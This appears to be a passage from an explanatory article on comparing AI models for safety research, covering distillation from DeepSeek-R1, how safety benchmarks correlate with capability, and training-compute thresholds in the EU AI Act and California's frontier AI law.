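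### A student, its teacher and a model of the same size

DeepSeek's R1 experiments allow these measures to be compared on real models. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on R1's written answers and another with reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. Alibaba had pretrained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The last row of the table is a crude capability score, the mean of DeepSeek's published results for each model on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

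| Measure | Qwen 32B, no teacher | Qwen 32B, taught by R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion | 37 billion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining compute, including the teacher's | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining loss | same base model, same loss | same base model, same loss | not directly comparable |
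| Mean of three benchmarks | 47.4 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

All three models used almost the same amount of pretraining compute, with the student slightly ahead of its teacher. Including the compute used to generate the training data hardly changes this. If each of the 800,000 samples were as long as R1's average answer to a competition problem, 8,793 tokens, generating them would have taken about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.015% of the student's pretraining compute. Only adding the compute that trained R1 would noticeably change the student's position. It would roughly double the student's total, which is still a small step on a logarithmic axis but would put the student well to the right of its teacher, even though the teacher outperforms it.

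The benchmark average orders the models more sensibly, placing the student about two-thirds of the way from its undistilled counterpart to R1. A time horizon should also separate the student from that counterpart, since METR tests finished models, but a twofold error could hide the gap between the student and R1. Capability scores and time horizons therefore reflect the ability a student gains through distillation. Another student that had learned as much from a different teacher would get the same position on both measures.

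### The objection to capability as an axis

Results on many safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of chat models' safety benchmark results with their capability scores and with training compute. Two of the benchmarks measure whether answers match human preferences. MT-Bench uses language models to grade answers to 80 conversational questions, and Chatbot Arena lets people vote between two anonymous models.

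| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure MT-Bench looks like another capability test. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general capability gain as progress on safety. A graph of capability against a benchmark like MT-Bench would rise for much the same reason that scores on two capability tests rise together.

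TruthfulQA, on which larger models once did worse, is one of the eight benchmarks in the capability score that Ruan and colleagues built. Plotting TruthfulQA results against that score would therefore partly compare the test with itself.

A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is unrelated to safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems should cause fewer accidents but could do more harm if misused. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are arguably closer to tests of helpfulness than of safety, so the objection is weaker for a behaviour such as harm avoidance, which can change while capability stays the same.

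But harm avoidance also depends on whose behaviour a model learned to copy, which no capability score measures. Tang and Yen's two groups of Qwen2.5-7B students both improved on exam questions, but the students of the cautious teacher avoided harm far more often than those of the reckless one. On a graph of harm avoidance against exam scores, one group would appear directly above the other. A researcher can fit a line to safety scores against capability and study how far each model lies above or below it, which removes the part that capability explains. Most of the gap between these students would remain, and explaining it would require knowing which teacher each group had.

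### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers need a number that a company can calculate before it releases a model, and they have mostly chosen compute. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety evaluations and reporting serious incidents. The Act still mentions parameters in recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose.

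In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission replaced the billion-parameter threshold with one based on training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and training examples in one number, but called compute an imperfect proxy for capability. An earlier draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

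The Commission's examples show that parameter count and training compute can rank models in opposite orders. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold. One with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds it. The smaller model has the same parameter and token counts as Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba distilled from larger models.

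What counts as training compute depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, including samples they later discard. A developer who builds a student model on another model's weights has to include the compute that trained those weights, but the guidelines exclude the compute that trained a distillation teacher.

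For R1's 32-billion-parameter student, the total therefore includes Alibaba's pretraining and, if the samples are not public, the compute used to generate them with R1, but not DeepSeek's training of R1. That training took more than 6,000 times the compute estimated for generating the samples. There is a practical case for excluding a teacher's training. Qwen3-0.6B had two teachers, whose pretraining took about 6.9 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Including both would bring the 0.6-billion-parameter model's total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would presume that it poses systemic risk.

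*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, reads the guidelines differently. It treats a distilled version of a large model as general-purpose if the large model met the test. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, which explicitly excludes the teacher's training.

The guidelines give the formula 6 × total parameters × tokens only for dense models. Applying it by mistake to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, would put the model well above the systemic-risk threshold, although its actual training compute is well below it.

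According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 long answers would take about 0.04% of its pretraining compute for each pass through the data, so distillation can transform a model without coming near that limit. The FAQ gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

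California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition does not mention the training of a teacher model. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but below California's.

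At the end of 2026, people disagreed about where to set a national threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* covers remarks that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made on November 30 about a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. Leading models now use around 10^27, and Sacks argued that a threshold a hundred times lower would burden small developers with rules meant for the most advanced systems. As training compute grows, any fixed threshold covers models further behind the leading ones. A higher threshold would avoid that, but it would also exempt more small models that get their ability from a powerful teacher model.

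### What to report for each model

No single measure covers all three changes, so a safety study has to describe each model with several facts. The short table below lists them for R1's 32-billion-parameter student.

| Fact | Entry | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | Memory needed and how many facts the model can store |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | Computation for each token |
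| Training tokens | 18 trillion | Training compute and degree of overtraining |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1, through 800,000 written samples | Abilities and tendencies the student may have copied |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on those samples, with no reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | How the model applies its abilities, including what it refuses |

Besides naming the teacher, a study should report whether the student learned from written text or from probabilities, how many examples it saw, and whether it shares a base model with the teacher, because each of these changed what students picked up in the experiments of 2025 and 2026. The post-training entry needs similar detail, because preference training and safety fine-tuning moved harm avoidance in opposite directions in the same Granite model.

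Developers of open models publish many of these facts. For closed models, European law requires companies to record the architecture, training process and compute, but they give that record to the EU's AI Office only when it asks. The public gets a summary of the training content. Researchers studying closed models will often have to enter "undisclosed" for all five facts, and then they cannot tell whether a difference between two models comes from size, teacher or post-training.
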